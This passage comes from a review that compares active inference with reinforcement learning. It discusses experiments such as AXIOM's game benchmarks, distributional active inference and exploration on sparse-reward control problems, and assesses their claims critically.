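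If two frameworks can express the same agents, neither covers behaviour that the other can't, and people can carry algorithms from one to the other, directly according to Millidge. But the equivalence doesn't show that a brain uses either framework, or that the two are equally easy to use. Roman and Arabic numerals can name the same whole numbers, but almost everyone finds long division easier in Arabic ones. Byrnes's complaint was about ease of use, so a proof of equivalence doesn't answer it. Such a proof also doesn't show which framework leads engineers to build agents that learn faster, which they can find out only by testing the agents.

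### Matching deep RL

Early active inference agents solved very simple problems on small grids. At the start of his doctorate, Millidge replaced the tables in their models with deep neural networks, and the new agents got results similar to those of deep RL. He concluded that the simple models had limited the earlier agents, and that active inference itself had "no particular secret sauce" for practical tasks.

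*Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that active inference "has not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL" and that attempts to apply it have mostly rediscovered familiar ways of encouraging exploration.

Small test problems have also made active inference's performance hard to judge. Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026), in *JAXbounce*, note that earlier active inference agents played Pong-like games on grids as small as 5 by 6. They built a continuous version in which an agent has to catch a falling ball, sometimes from noisy images, and included a simple controller for comparison. The controller uses a little arithmetic to predict where the ball will land and moves the bat there. For example, a ball 1 unit above the bat, falling at 0.5 units a second and drifting right at 0.2, will land in 2 seconds, 0.4 units to the right.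 The active inference agent simulates at least 100 plans at every step and picks the one that best fits its preference for contact. Both estimate the ball's position the same way, so comparing them isolates the value of the planning.

### AXIOM

The most striking scores for active inference come from a program that learns simple video games. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) tested the program, AXIOM, on ten games that they had created for the purpose. Several of the researchers work at VERSES, a company with which Friston is also affiliated. They compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns without a model of the world, and DreamerV3, which learns a model with neural networks. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game from the pixels on the screen, and they ran each one ten times. The table gives the average total reward for each agent and for a version of AXIOM without the information-gain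 term.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

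Heins and colleagues write that AXIOM did at least as well as both BBF and DreamerV3 in every game, but by these averages it lost to both on Cross and Drive. It beat both in six games and tied with the better one in the other two. On Gold and Hunt, BBF and DreamerV3 had learned almost nothing by the end, although they improved with more training. AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

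AXIOM does learn faster, but curiosity doesn't explain it. Without the information-gain term, AXIOM scored higher in eight of the ten games than it did with the term, and it beat both rivals in nine. That version chooses plans by how much reward its model predicts, so it is essentially a model-based RL agent. Heins and colleagues explain that seeking information sometimes leads the agent to places where it learns a lot but loses points.

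AXIOM's advantage seems to come from its built-in assumptions that the screen contains distinct objects, that these usually move in simple ways, and that they only occasionally affect each other. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes these as the kind of dynamics found in arcade games. BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn such regularities from pixels. When AXIOM's designers also fixed the distance at which objects interact, tuning it for each game, its score rose in nine of the ten games. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered this knowledge by hand, and hope that later versions will learn it from data.

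AXIOM's scores also depend on how it learns. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge parts of its model that make similar predictions, so that it can generalise from single events. Without this step, its score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt, which shows that merging helps. A supporter could count this in favour of active inference, because AXIOM accepts a merger only if it lowers an expected free energy. But the experiment removed merging altogether, so it doesn't show that this test for a good merger is better than another.

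### Results from 2026

Akgül and colleagues instead started with distributional RL, in which an agent predicts the whole range of rewards it might get, not just the average. They added a compressed representation of the agent's situation and an estimate of how uncertain its predictions are, both derived from active inference. To see what these additions contributed, they also ran the same program without them.

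They ranked four methods by how quickly each learned seven tasks with simulated soft robots, with ten runs of each task. The full program had an average rank of 1.5, the version without active inference 2.0, and the two other RL methods 2.9 and 3.2. So adding active inference helped somewhat. But the program has no model of how the world changes and no explicit reward for information, so it lacks much of what people usually mean by active inference. In a simpler grid world, it outperformed ordinary distributional RL only when a single hidden dimension governed the whole grid. The two did about equally well when compression couldn't simplify the problem, which again suggests that the advantage came from a good representation.

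Nuijten and de Vries provide better evidence for the objective itself. They tested their agent on four standard control problems, such as swinging a pendulum up and keeping it upright. The reward was the same everywhere except near the goal, so it gave the agent no guidance until it had reached the goal once. Each agent learned from scratch over ten episodes, or 3,000 to 5,000 steps, with ten runs per problem. The strongest competing method was PETS, a model-based RL method, with an exploration bonus whose weight they tuned separately for each problem. The table gives the percentage of the last episode that each agent spent at the goal.

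| Problem | Full agent | Without information gain | PETS with tuned bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| Mountain car | 38 | 0 | 33 | 32 |
| Acrobot | 21 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 89 | 89 | 42 | 5 |

The agent needed information gain to reach the goal on three of the four problems. Without it, the agent could not foresee reaching the goal within its planning horizon, so every plan looked equally good and it stayed near where it started. On the fourth problem, the cart-pole, even random actions often swing the pole upright, so the agent found the goal without trying to explore.

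Random actions reached the goal on all three problems, so the zeros show that an agent needs some way to explore, but not that it needs this particular way. The comparison with PETS is more informative. The active inference agent clearly beat PETS on the pendulum and the cart-pole. On the mountain car the two were close, and neither did much better than chance. The result for the acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum, depends on the measure. Nuijten and de Vries had planned to count successful runs, and on that measure the agent's lead over PETS was not statistically significant. They changed the measure afterwards because random actions would have met their criterion in most episodes.

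Besides having different objectives, the two agents used different kinds of model, different planning methods and different measures of what there was to learn. Nuijten and de Vries also gave PETS much smaller networks than its inventors had used, to match their own agent's, which may have hurt its performance. So the result could reflect a better estimate of uncertainty or a better planner as well as a better objective.

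Nuijten and de Vries describe their results as a proof of concept. When they put walls close to the cart, no method succeeded, because their model couldn't represent the collisions. They also confirm that the strength of the agent's preferences plays the same role as the weight on an exploration bonus. It has the practical advantage that one setting worked for all four problems, whereas the best weight for PETS ranged from 0 to 10. But information gain grows with the number of dimensions in the model and the preference doesn't, so they expect larger problems to need a different setting. Engineers would then have to tune the preference strength, as they already do with a bonus's weight.
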